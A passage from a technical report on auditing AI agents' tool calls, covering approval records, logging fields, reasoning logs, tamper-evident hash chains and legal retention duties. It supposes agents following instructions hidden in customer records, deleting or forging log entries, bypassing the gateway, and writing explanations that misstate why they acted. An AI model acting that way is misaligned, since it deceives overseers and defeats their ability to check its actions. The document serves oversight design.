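They designed the framework for a model's life cycle, so its identifiers fit a tool call poorly. The tool, its inputs and the person represented would mostly end up in `details`, where each developer might name them differently. Surapani and colleagues start from the tool call instead. They list seven groups of information to log:

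1. the instruction behind the call
2. the authority for it, including scope and time limits
3. the inputs
4. the outputs
5. the state of the delegation chain at that moment
6. the policy decision, including the matched rule and the approval status
7. links to the data that influenced the call.

In this scheme, approval is a status within the policy decision. That works for an action approval, which belongs to one call, but less well for the install approval of 3 March, which covers thousands of calls and has its own requester, evidence and expiry date. Repeating these details in every call record would waste space, and the copies could become inconsistent. A connector log works better if it combines the separate approval events of Ojewale and colleagues with the per-call fields of Surapani and colleagues, linked by an ID.

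### What current products log

Workato sells software for connecting business applications. Its *MCP Control Plane* describes a gateway for connectors that logs the user, sign-in method, network address, tool, inputs, outputs, and duration of each tool call, and whether the call succeeded. A separate audit trail records each change administrators make, such as adding a tool or altering a limit, and who made it. The table compares these logs with those of Claude Code and with the two frameworks.

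| Information | Ojewale and colleagues | Surapani and colleagues | Claude Code | Workato |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what decided | Owner of a separate decision event | Approval status and matched rule | Accept or reject, with a general source | Not listed for tool calls |
| Reason and conditions | Rationale, constraints and references | Scope, time limits and risk score | No field for a person's reason | Not listed for tool calls |
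| Person represented | One `actor` field | The whole delegation chain | User's account | User who made the call |
| Tool and inputs | In free-form `details` | Yes, with sensitive values removed | Only with detailed logging, for most connectors | Yes |
| Link from approval to call | Shared identifiers | Both in one record | `tool_use_id` | Not listed |

The data owner could learn a lot about the export from Workato's log, including its inputs and output, but less about why anyone thought it was allowed, because the log's documented fields don't refer to an approval. The log also can't identify the person behind a call made with Workato's default sign-in method, a single shared token that Workato recommends for development and testing.

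Claude Code's log connects each permission decision to the call's result, but even with detailed logging it shortens individual input values longer than 512 characters. An investigator might see the start of a long email but not the sentence that caused a complaint.

*Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex similarly logs whether a call was approved, denied or aborted, and whether the decision came from a setting or the user. Each result links to the decision, and the first entry of a session records the approval policy in force.

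The documented fields in all three products leave out much of the approval record, including the purpose, evidence, conditions and expiry date. A firm has to keep these in its own register and add the approval's ID to each call. The gateway is a good place to add the ID because it already checks whether the connector is approved.

### Recording the agent's reasoning

Many models produce text about what they are doing before they output a tool call. On 12 May, the agent might have written, "`find_customer` cannot search for missing email addresses, so I will export the full list and check it." The firm has to decide whether to store this text.

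*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) recommends a reusable design for an audit trail that records why an agent acted as well as what it did. The trail should preserve the agent's chain of reasoning and link each action to the request that triggered it. The paper's sample code stores the time, session, function name, phase and any error, but has no field for reasoning.

The agent's stated reasoning can save an investigator a lot of time. Here it suggests that the agent chose the export because the search tool had a gap, which the firm can check by trying the search. If the explanation is correct, a better filter in `find_customer` might prevent more exports than a warning to staff would. Stated reasoning can also reveal a misunderstanding, for example if the agent wrote that Owen had asked for a copy of the database.

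The agent's explanation can't prove what caused the call, though. A model produces its explanation the same way it produces any other text, and nothing guarantees that the explanation mentions what influenced the call. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues that Ojewale and colleagues cite, deals with written reasoning that misrepresents the basis of a model's answer. Suppose a customer's record contained a hidden instruction to export the whole database. An agent influenced by that instruction could still write that an export was the quickest way to answer Owen.

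A record of what the model received is better evidence. Surapani and colleagues describe a research system, the Provenance-Centric Agentic System, that records which earlier data each step depended on as the step runs. With such a record, an investigator can find every document that reached the model before the export. They can also repeat the task with and without a suspicious document, using the same model version. If the agent exports the database in 15 of 20 runs with the document and in 1 of 20 without it, that is strong evidence that the document makes the export more likely, whatever the agent wrote. It doesn't prove that the document caused the original export, because the agent sometimes exports the database without it.

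Keeping all this for every lookup would be expensive, so Surapani and colleagues suggest keeping full records of the data behind high-risk actions and summaries for the rest. Ojewale and colleagues caution that an audit trail establishes the order of events but not whether one event caused another. People have to judge causes and responsibility from the context.

A firm may not have access to the model's reasoning. Anthropic leaves the model's thinking out of Claude Code's logged responses and removes it even from the optional logs of complete requests and responses. That leaves the text the model addresses to the user. The firm should store this text in a field labelled as the agent's own statement, separate from the fields the gateway fills in, so that nobody later mistakes the agent's explanation for something the gateway observed.

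### Identifiers that connect the logs

A single export can leave entries in the AI application, the gateway, the connector and the database. An investigator can try to match these by time, but with dozens of agents at work, several calls may fall in the same second. The systems need to share identifiers:

- an approval ID, which connects a decision to everything done under it
- a task ID, which connects all the calls that followed from one request
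- a call ID, which connects the decision on one tool call to its result
- a trace ID, which travels with a request from one system to the next.

Claude Code and Cowork provide the middle two as `prompt.id` and `tool_use_id`. Their counter for ordering events can restart when a session resumes, so Anthropic says to sort by timestamp first and use the counter only for events with the same timestamp.

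Many systems carry the trace ID in `traceparent`, a standard request header. When tracing is on, Claude Code sends this header to connectors it reaches over the web. By default, it doesn't send the header if the firm routes model requests through its own proxy, because some proxies reject headers they don't recognise. Firms with a proxy, which are often the ones that take logging most seriously, have to turn the header back on with a separate setting.

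Identifiers are harder to share between companies, because the vendor of the customer database may not want to hand over its internal logs. Ojewale and colleagues propose a signed pointer, which gives the location and ID of a log entry along with a few harmless details. The firm can store the vendor's pointer with its own record of the export, and an auditor can later ask the vendor for that entry.

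### OpenTelemetry and other shared formats

Even with common identifiers, one product may call a field `user` that another calls `actor`. Claude Code, Cowork and Codex all export their logs using OpenTelemetry, an open standard for how software reports its activity to monitoring tools. The standard specifies how to send an entry, and separate conventions for generative AI specify the field names.

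Those conventions are still unfinished. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has the status "Development" and tells the makers of existing software not to switch to a newer version by default. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, version 1.39 added conventions for MCP, and version 1.41 changed how software names a tool call. A saved search for the old field would miss new entries, possibly without an error. TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI systems, notes that the conventions now develop separately from the rest of OpenTelemetry, and advises firms to adopt them and track the version.

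The contents list for OpenTelemetry's agent conventions includes creating an agent, invoking one, running a workflow and executing a tool, but not approving an action. For an audit log, this gap is a bigger problem than changing names, because two products can both follow the conventions and still describe a refusal in incompatible ways, or not at all.

Firms fill the gap by converting logs from one format to another. Elastic, which makes log-search software, converts Claude Code's entries to its own common format, filing permission decisions under identity and access management and completed tool calls under processes. An analyst who searches only the process entries will find a call without the decision that allowed it, so the converted entries must keep the call ID to link the two.

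A firm that starts now can use OpenTelemetry to transport its entries, and use OpenTelemetry's draft names for agents and tools where they fit. It should put its approval fields under its own prefix, as in `firm.approval.id`, so that they can't clash with names OpenTelemetry adds later. Each entry should also include the format version, so that someone reading it two years later knows what the fields meant when the reviewer filled them in.

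## Making the log complete and hard to alter

The log entry for the 12 May export helps the data owner only if the gateway wrote it and nobody has changed it since. If the gateway never wrote the entry, someone has to compare the log with a record kept elsewhere to discover the omission. If someone later changes the number of exported records in the entry from 1,900 to 1, cryptography can expose the change, provided the firm set it up beforehand.

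A log can pass every test for alteration and still be false. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent's application protect its own log with a hash chain, a cryptographic seal explained below. They then made the application falsify the log in 28 runs, leaving out the model's reply in 14 and adding a sentence the model never produced in the other 14. The seal verified in all 28 runs because the application had sealed entries that were already false. Comparing the log with one kept outside the application exposed every falsification.

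### Four places to record

A tool call leaves the agent's application, passes through the gateway and the connector, and reaches the outside service. A firm can record it at any of these points.

| Place | What it sees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's application | The user's words, the prompts on the screen, and calls that the model requested but the application never sent | Other applications' calls, and what the service actually did |
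| Gateway | Every call routed through it, with inputs, refusals and results | Calls that take another route, and the user's words unless the application passes them on |
| Connector | Each call as it arrived, and the requests it made to the service | Calls that the gateway refused, and calls through other connectors |
| Outside service | Every request that reached it, by any route | Refused calls, approvals, and often the person behind a shared account |

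The gateway is usually the best place for the main log because the firm controls it and it can record refused calls as well as completed ones. The service's log is the best check on the gateway, although some services log changes but not reads. If the vendor runs the connector and keeps its log, the firm needs a contract that gives it access to that log.

Applications can lose log entries by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sent several, SWE-agent rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found rejected replies missing from the logs of 19 of its 28 runs with one model. The rejected calls never ran, so the logs were accurate about completed actions, but an investigator looking for attempted actions would have missed these calls.

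Careful reading often fails to reveal that a log has been altered. Researchers changed one passage in each of 115 logs, and the best of three AI models at telling altered logs from originals flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Human readers, by majority vote of three, flagged 37% and 10%. The researchers also had a language model assess the source code of 16 frameworks for building agents. It found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that ran the agent, and a model from another company also found none.

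A gateway's log covers every call only if agents have no other way to reach the service. The firm can keep access tokens in the gateway so that agents never hold them, and ask the vendor to refuse requests from any network address but the gateway's. In one set of 84 runs, Dai and colleagues confined each agent to a network whose only exit was the logging server, and no connection bypassed it.

They also tested an application that deceived the model by changing a failed software test into a pass before the model received the result. The outside log of messages to the model therefore recorded the same false result. A separate log of the programs that had run still showed the failure, and it exposed the deception in all 11 runs that had a failed result to change. For a connector, the equivalent is the service's own log, which shows how many records left the database regardless of what the agent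 or the user was told.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

An agent that can delete log entries can remove the evidence of its own actions. It might follow instructions hidden in a customer record, or delete large log files when a user asks it to free up disk space. Letting the agent write entries is just as dangerous, because it could record an approval that nobody gave. The gateway, rather than the agent, should therefore write the log.

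The firm can divide access to the log like this:

- The gateway's account can add entries but can't change or delete them.
- Investigators can read entries.
- An administrator outside the team that runs the agents manages the storage and its retention settings.
- Agents have no account on the storage, and no connector to it.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorisation system that keeps its log on a different machine from the agent. The agent's machine holds neither the keys nor the policy. Someone who takes over that machine can still send misleading requests, but can't edit the log entries about them.

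### When the gateway can't write to the log

The gateway should write one entry before it sends a call and another when the result arrives. If the gateway crashes between the two, the first entry shows that a call may have gone out, and someone can check the database for the result. A gateway that writes only afterwards would have no record of that call.

If the gateway can't write the first entry, it can refuse the call or send it anyway. Refusing lets anyone who can disrupt the log stop the firm's agents, while sending the call lets that person act without a record. The right choice depends on how much harm the action could do. An action that needs a person's approval should wait until the log works again. Single-record lookups can continue for a limited time while the gateway saves entries on its own disk and forwards them later.

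When the protected storage is unavailable, the gateway can keep log entries on its own disk and will rarely run out of space. If agents make 10,000 calls over an eight-hour day, a 40-minute outage affects about 830 of them, and at 1 kilobyte each their entries would take up less than a megabyte. But the gateway's administrator could edit those entries before they reach the protected storage, so there should be a limit on how long the gateway keeps allowing calls during an outage. An hour might be a reasonable limit for lookups.

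Software can refuse a call that it fails to log only if it writes to the log before acting. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) presents a system that records agents' actions on a personal computer. If any step of the recording process fails, the system adds no entry. But the agent runs a command before submitting the result for recording, so a recording failure comes too late to stop the command.

### Reconciling 10,000 calls with 10,120 requests

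Suppose the gateway logs 10,000 calls to the customer database in one day, while the database logs 10,120 requests under the agents' credentials. The firm has to explain the extra 120 requests. The table lists the likely causes, with invented numbers.

| Possible cause | How to recognise it | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| One call needed several requests, such as a long result fetched page by page | The same call ID with consecutive page numbers | 58 |
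| The connector repeated a request after a timeout | The same call ID and inputs, seconds apart | 31 |
| A person or another program used the same credentials | A known application other than the gateway | 12 |
| The two logs divide the day at different times | A match in the gateway's log for the day before or after | 9 |
| The gateway sent a call but lost the entry | The gateway's network address, during a known fault | 6 |
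| An agent or a thief reached the database without the gateway | A valid token from an unknown address | 4 |

The first four causes account for 110 requests and don't involve missing agent calls, although the 12 made under shared credentials show that the firm needs separate accounts. For the six lost entries, the firm should add new entries dated today and marked as reconstructed, because inserting them under the old date would itself alter the log. It should treat the last four requests as a security incident until someone finds the source.

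Matching individual calls is safer than comparing totals. If 30 of the gateway's calls had timed out before reaching the database, 150 database requests would have no match, yet the totals would still differ by 120. The totals can even be equal when each log is missing entries that the other has. Someone therefore has to look for both gateway calls missing from the database's log and database requests missing from the gateway's.

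Some differences between records remain unexplained. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which a mail gateway shows four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's signed log shows only three. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. Because the account is shared, the records aren't enough to determine which happened. Zhao's verdict is "undecidable" until another record, such as one identifying the program that sent the email, provides the missing information.

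Zhao also proves that an agent's own log can't confirm a claim such as "a person approves every email". If the log shows two approved emails, the agent may have sent only those two, or it may have sent a third without approval and left it out. The log would be identical in both cases, so no test of it can distinguish them. If the log of approvals is complete, one email in the mail gateway's log without a matching approval disproves the claim. Confirming the claim requires an independent record that would have included any unapproved email.

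### How a hash chain exposes a change

The fingerprint the firm already computes for tool lists is a hash, which changes whenever the text does. SHA-256, a widely used method, always produces a 32-byte hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

In a hash chain, each log entry's hash is computed from both the entry and the previous entry's hash, so changing one entry affects every hash after it. Hashing each entry separately offers little protection, because anyone who can change an entry can also replace its hash.

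A toy version with four-digit fingerprints shows the effect. The log computes each entry's fingerprint by multiplying the previous fingerprint by 7, adding the number of customer records returned, and keeping the last four digits. The chain starts from 5000.

| Entry | Records returned | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint if entry 2 is changed to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. `read_customer` | 1 | 5001 | 5001 |
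| 2. `export_customers` | 1,900 | 6907 | 5008 |
| 3. `read_customer` | 1 | 8350 | 5057 |

For entry 2, the original calculation is 5001 × 7 + 1,900 = 36,907, which gives the fingerprint 6907. Suppose an administrator changes 1,900 to 1 to hide the export. A reader who repeats the calculation gets 5008, which doesn't match the stored 6907. If the administrator also replaces 6907 with 5008, entry 3 no longer matches, because its fingerprint should now be 5057 rather than 8350.

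The toy method is easy to cheat, since 11,900 records would also give 6907. A real log uses a function like this one, with `hashlib` and `json` imported as before:

```python
def chain_hash(previous_hash, number, entry):
    text = json.dumps([previous_hash, number, entry],
                      sort_keys=True, separators=(",", ":"),
                      ensure_ascii=False)
    return hashlib.sha256(text.encode("utf-8")).hexdigest()
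```

The entry number makes gaps easier to locate. *aiAuthZ* uses the same three inputs, and its checking program reports whether the first problem is a missing number, a broken link to the previous entry or a changed entry.

### Why the latest fingerprint has to leave the firm

An administrator who controls the whole log can continue the repair to the end by replacing the fingerprints of entries 2 and 3 with 5008 and 5057. All three entries then fit together, and the chain contains no sign of the change. A computer could rebuild a chain of a million entries in seconds.

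*BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents that design genomes, reports this limit in its log. Its hash chain detects accidental damage and tampering by people without full access, but not a rewrite by someone who controls both the log and the program that checks it. Removing entries from the end is even easier, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain. The checker therefore needs the latest hash and the number of entries from an independent source.

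Suppose the firm had emailed its outside auditor "3 entries, latest fingerprint 8350" on the evening of 12 May. The rebuilt chain ends in 5057, so the auditor would notice the change. With a real hash, the administrator has no practical way to make the rebuilt chain end in the original value. Engineers call sending the fingerprint to an outside party "anchoring". The auditor receives only a short string, which contains no customer data.

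Even with anchoring, the administrator can rewrite a day's entries unnoticed until that evening's email, so the firm might anchor every hour instead. Someone also has to compare the log with the anchors, and the auditor should ask questions when an expected anchor doesn't arrive. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log doesn't remove the need to trust the operator if the operator controls it. The same applies to anchors, so keeping them in a second database run by the same administrator would not provide an independent check.

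### Proving that one entry is present

Checking a single entry against an anchored hash chain means processing every entry from that one to the anchor. If the firm wants to show a customer one entry from a log of a million, it would have to hand over a large part of the log or ask for trust. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, solves this by combining hashes in pairs. Here `H` is the hash function, and A to D are the hashes of four entries:

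```
                 Root = H(AB, CD)
                /                \
        AB = H(A, B)          CD = H(C, D)
         /       \             /       \
        A         B           C         D
     entry 1   entry 2     entry 3   entry 4
```

The firm publishes the root. To prove that entry 2 is in the log, it gives the customer entry 2, its position, and the hashes A and CD. The customer then does the following:

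1. Compute B from entry 2.
2. Combine A and B to get AB.
3. Combine AB and CD to get the root.
4. Compare the result with the published root.

If the root the customer computes matches the published root, entry 2 was in the log when the firm published that root. The two hashes that the firm supplied form an inclusion proof, and they don't reveal the contents of the other entries.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries needs a proof of 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. At 512 bytes per entry, the log itself would take up about 537 megabytes. A similar proof, called a consistency proof, shows that a later version of the log still contains the whole earlier version, with new entries only at the end.

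### Where these methods come from

Cryptographers developed methods for making records hard to alter long before there were AI agents to log. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) proposed ways to date a document so that its owner couldn't change the date, even with the time-stamping service's help. According to *Digital Timestamping* (1994), a mailing-list post, their approach involved publishing a combined hash somewhere hard to alter, such as an advertisement in the Sunday *New York Times*.

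*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a way to protect logs on a machine that an attacker might take over. The machine protects each entry with a secret key, then uses an irreversible calculation to derive the next key from it. If the machine erases the old keys, an attacker who takes it over can't forge earlier entries. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) quotes Kelsey's caveat that such logs work only if the machine behaves correctly when it writes them.

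In 2009, Crosby and Wallach published tree structures that keep proofs short even for very large logs. Zhang cites their result that a log of 80 million events needs a proof of only 3 kilobytes. Certificate Transparency, which Laurie, Langley and Kasper specified in 2013, applied Merkle trees to the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. These certificates go into public logs, where website owners can look for any they didn't request. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes another tamper-evident record for agents, traces its design to the same line of work and presents only its combination of earlier techniques as new.

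### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype of about 1,500 lines of Python that combines a hash chain, Merkle trees and anchoring. The prototype intercepts each tool call, writes a structured entry and adds it to the chain. After every 100 entries, it builds a Merkle tree and combines the root with that of the previous batch, so removing a whole batch leaves a visible gap. It then prepares the combined root for a public blockchain, a database that many independent computers maintain. The entries stay off the blockchain.

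The evaluation added one layer at a time and measured each version on simulated workloads of 10,000 entries. The detection tests edited or deleted an entry at ten positions in the log. They also created forks, which are alternative versions of the log that split off from the original.

| Version | Median time per entry | Bytes per entry | Edits and deletions detected | Forks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
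| Plain log | 20.3 µs | 272 | 0% | 0% |
| Structured entries | 6.0 µs | 476 | 0% | 0% |
| With hash chain | 48.2 µs | 477 | 90% | 0% |
| With Merkle trees | 48.8 µs | 512 | 100% | 0% |
| With anchoring | 47.6 µs | 512 | 100% | 100% |

The full system adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per entry compared with the plain log. The paper's summary gives the overhead as 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, but the table shows that those figures are totals. About one entry in a hundred takes much longer, around 30 milliseconds, because the recorder has to close the batch and sign the root. That is still short compared with the time a model takes to produce a reply.

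The hash chain alone missed changes to the final entry, because no later entry contained its hash. The Merkle trees caught these changes in the test. However, an attacker who controls the machine could remove the latest entries along with their tree, so the 100% result depends on copies kept elsewhere. None of the versions without anchoring detected a fork, because each branch is valid on its own.

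Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring 100,000 entries in batches of 100 costs $6,885 on Ethereum and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. They measured the computation on a test network and assumed the prices. At 10,000 calls a day, anchoring would cost about $251,000 a year on Ethereum or $84 on the cheaper network. Batches of 1,000 would cut the cost to a tenth but leave ten times as many entries open to alteration before each anchor.

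### Right to History

Zhang's system, PunkGo, is meant for people who run agents on their own computers, where no outside provider keeps a log. Agents submit actions to a small program that checks their permissions and a usage budget, adds an entry to a Merkle tree and returns a receipt. Some actions wait for a person's approval, and the log includes both the request and the person's answer.

Recording took a median of 0.7 milliseconds for a read and about 1.3 milliseconds for other actions, and the program handled roughly 400 actions a second. An inclusion proof for a log of 10,000 entries was only 448 bytes but took 19 milliseconds to produce, because the current version loads every hash first. Zhang abandoned a test with 100,000 entries because filling the log took too long. That performance is acceptable for one person's agents, but a firm with 10,000 calls a day would reach 100,000 entries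 in ten days.

In one test, Zhang changed the third of five entries directly in the database, and that entry's inclusion proof failed, as it should. In another, PunkGo logged all 15 permitted actions but none of the five forbidden ones it blocked. Zhang left rejections out deliberately and describes logging them as a possible extension. A firm would need that extension to keep a record of refused calls.

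PunkGo doesn't protect against a user with full control of the computer, who could stop the program and rebuild the tree. PunkGo can export signed roots for anchoring but doesn't yet publish them anywhere.

### What neither system can show

Neither system can show that an entry was true when written. PunkGo records what the agent reports about a command and checks the report's format, but not whether the output exists. If an agent exported 1,900 records and reported one, PunkGo would seal the false number. Agent Flight Recorder makes false entries harder to create by intercepting calls itself, but acknowledges that nobody can trust entries written after an attacker takes over the machine.

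Neither system can show that its log is complete. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude completeness from their goals because an action that bypasses the recorder is never logged. Zhang lists completeness among PunkGo's guarantees, but the guarantee covers only actions that agents submit and that pass the permission and budget checks. Both papers suggest running the recorder on hardware that can prove which code it is running. An outsider could then check that nobody had modified the recorder, but an agent might still bypass it.

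### When write-once storage is enough

Write-once storage accepts new entries but blocks anyone from changing or deleting them until a set date. It would prevent someone from removing the entry for the 12 May export, whereas a hash chain would only reveal the removal. The firm should choose a product whose lock no administrator can lift early, and give control of the storage account to someone who doesn't run the agents or the gateway.

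Bindschaedler and colleagues consider hash chains with write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, though they didn't test that combination against their own system. A rough estimate suggests that storage costs are too small to affect the choice. At 512 bytes per entry, 10,000 calls a day produce about 1.9 gigabytes a year, which would cost about 6 cents a month to store at an assumed price of 3 cents per gigabyte per month. Agent Flight Recorder also needs storage for the entries, because an anchored hash can't restore a lost one. Its main added burden is managing signing keys, blockchain payments and software that few auditors know how to check.

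| Arrangement | Whom or what the reader must trust | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain in the gateway's own database | The gateway's administrator | Detecting accidental damage |
| Hash chain in write-once storage under separate administration | The storage provider, and the two administrators not to collude | Internal audits |
| The same, with daily anchors sent to an auditor or a time-stamping service | The auditor or service | Disputes in which both sides accept that party |
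| The same, with anchors on a public blockchain | The blockchain's continued operation | Disputes between organisations that can't agree on a neutral party |

For the invented firm, write-once storage and a daily email to the outside auditor would be enough. The firm should use the effort it saves to reconcile the log with the database every day, because none of the four arrangements would record a call that bypassed the gateway.

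## Legal duties, retention periods and privacy

Write-once storage locks log entries until a date that the invented firm has to choose. An investigator finds nothing if that date is too early, but a date that is too late leaves the firm holding personal data it no longer has a reason to keep. Laws set a minimum retention period for some records, but the firm has to choose the period for most of what an office agent does.

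### Logging and oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, requires logging only for high-risk AI systems. These are systems in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as filtering job applications or assessing people's creditworthiness. Annex III does not list looking up phone numbers or drafting sales emails, so most office agents are not high-risk.

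The classification depends on the use, though. If the firm's HR department connected the same agent to its recruitment inbox to filter applications, the agent would very likely become a high-risk system. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or markets it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. Under Article 25, a firm that repurposes a general-purpose agent for a high-risk use can take on the provider's duties as well as the deployer's.

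| Article | Who must comply | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it records events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | Build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, and keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |

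Under Article 12, the logs are for spotting risks and monitoring the system in use, but the article lists required fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For a recruitment agent, Article 12 doesn't expressly require a record of who approved an action, and it doesn't mention tamper evidence. A provider could therefore meet its wording with a log that omits much of the approval record.

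Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action either. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on its output), disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The Act generally requires two people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it, but only for remote biometric identification.

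Six months is a minimum, and the system's purpose may require a longer period. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can also change the period. The words "under its control" matter for connectors because a vendor that hosts the agent may hold all the logs, in which case the deployer depends on its contract with the vendor to get a copy.

None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for the Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

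Technical standards are supposed to fill in the detail that Article 12 omits. The international bodies ISO and IEC have been working on ISO/IEC 24970, which covers AI system logging. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, have been working on prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Both were still drafts in 2025, so a buyer should check their current status before accepting a vendor's claim to follow them. Even after a European standard is finished, following it gives a provider a legal presumption of compliance only once the EU's Official Journal lists the standard.

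### Duties that apply whatever the AI law requires

Older laws cover records based on the type of data or business involved, whether a person or an agent did the work. The table gives one example from each of four fields.

| Field | Rule | Exact duty |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection | GDPR, Article 33(5), and the same article of the UK GDPR | Document every personal data breach, with its facts, its effects and the action taken |
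| Investment services | EU directive MiFID II, Article 16(7) | Keep electronic communications about client orders for five years, or up to seven if the regulator asks |
| Company tax | UK Finance Act 1998, Schedule 18 | Keep the records behind a tax return for six years from the end of the accounting period |
| Health care | US HIPAA Security Rule, section 164.312(b) | Record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data |

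If the export of 12 May counts as a personal data breach, the firm must document it, even if it is too minor to report. The firm must also notify the regulator, where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The action record already shows when the export happened, how many records it included and where they went. Without that record, the firm would have to spend part of the 72 hours finding this out.

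Retention periods can differ widely from one message to another. If an agent at an investment firm receives a client's order by email, the firm must keep the email for five years, but there may be no law requiring it to keep the agent's draft reply to a supplier at all. Contracts can add duties too. The card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, requires businesses that handle card data to keep audit logs for 12 months, with the latest three months ready for immediate analysis.

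### The six-agency guidance

Guidance doesn't bind anyone by itself, but it shows what security agencies and regulators expect a careful organisation to do. On 1 May, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance with five other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) treats accountability as a separate risk. Agents may start secondary tasks or create sub-agents that operators can't see, and the same prompt can lead to different actions on different days.

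In one of its scenarios, several agents jointly approve payments or update records, and the outcome is wrong. Each agent made a small part of the decision and the logs are scattered, so nobody can establish which component or design choice caused the error. In another, an attacker uses a minor tool to gain control of a procurement agent's broad permissions. The resulting log entries look legitimate because they carry a trusted agent's identity, which delays detection.

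On human approval, the agencies recommend that:

- system designers or operators decide which actions need approval, never the agent
- a person approves actions that would be costly to get wrong, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records
- software holds any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it
- agents have no write access to logs.

The last two would also help if a malicious insider asked an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs" at the same time. The agent would do both because its permissions allow it.

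The agencies also want organisations to monitor prompts, tool calls, memory and internal reasoning. They acknowledge that such logs become large and repetitive and recommend storage-efficient methods, but they give no retention period. Their most restrictive advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A firm that followed it strictly would not connect an agent to health records, even with excellent logging.

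### The FCA's good practice and the Singapore Consensus

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises businesses that already have binding duties, so its advice carries more weight with them. It published *AI in financial services* (2026) on 19 October. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), the publication contains 20 short case studies and creates no new requirements. The law firm lists clearly defined human oversight and escalation triggers among the features the FCA found in firms that use AI responsibly.

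The examples of poor practice are more useful for designing an approval gate. The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that some firms had no formal process to test, challenge and approve uses of AI, which left gaps in auditability and documentation. Others added governance after deployment, and when risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate them. The FCA also wants human oversight to be meaningful rather than a box-ticking exercise. A log showing thousands of approvals made in two seconds each would suggest that a firm's oversight does not meet that standard.

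Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) advises firms to be ready to explain who oversees an AI model day to day and who is ultimately accountable for its deployment. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* says incident reporting must cover significant AI failures and near-misses. A refused call may be the only trace of a near-miss, which is another reason to log refusals.

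The FCA is planning a framework for agents in finance that will cover identity, delegated authority and accountability. In the meantime, it has a page for firms, technology providers and social media platforms, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the regulator is mainly concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. Firms have to identify which of these activities need authorisation.

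The 2026 Singapore Consensus has no legal force, but it divides the work more clearly than the FCA or the six agencies do. It followed a May meeting of researchers, AI companies and governments, and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. One of its ten principles for agents is auditability, which means authorised people can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after a task.

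| Who | Task |
|---|---|
| Agent developers | Build logging that captures inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, including rejected plans, and give users a way to inspect what the agent did for them |
| Deployers | Adapt the logging to their own use, protect the logs, make them tamper-evident and set up alerts |
| Whoever coordinates several agents | Keep the logs consistent across agents and organisations |

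The Consensus describes regulators as converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. That description goes further than the wording of Article 12 of the EU AI Act. A deployer can use these properties as a checklist when buying, because it can't switch on logging that the developer never built.

The *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, part of Australia's standard for its own government agencies, also calls for "transparent, auditable reasoning logs" that support human review and approval. Reasoning text often repeats what the agent has just read, so logging it copies more personal data.

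### How full logs conflict with privacy

If the log stores the full result of every `read_customer` call, it gradually becomes a second customer database. After 10,000 lookups, it may hold records on most of the firm's 1,900 customers, without the database's rules about which salesperson may see which region.

Logs also collect secrets, since a user may paste a password into a request or a tool may return an API key, which gives a program access to a service. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agent systems attract attackers because they hold prompts, company data and keys together. A log that copies all three is a target for the same reason.

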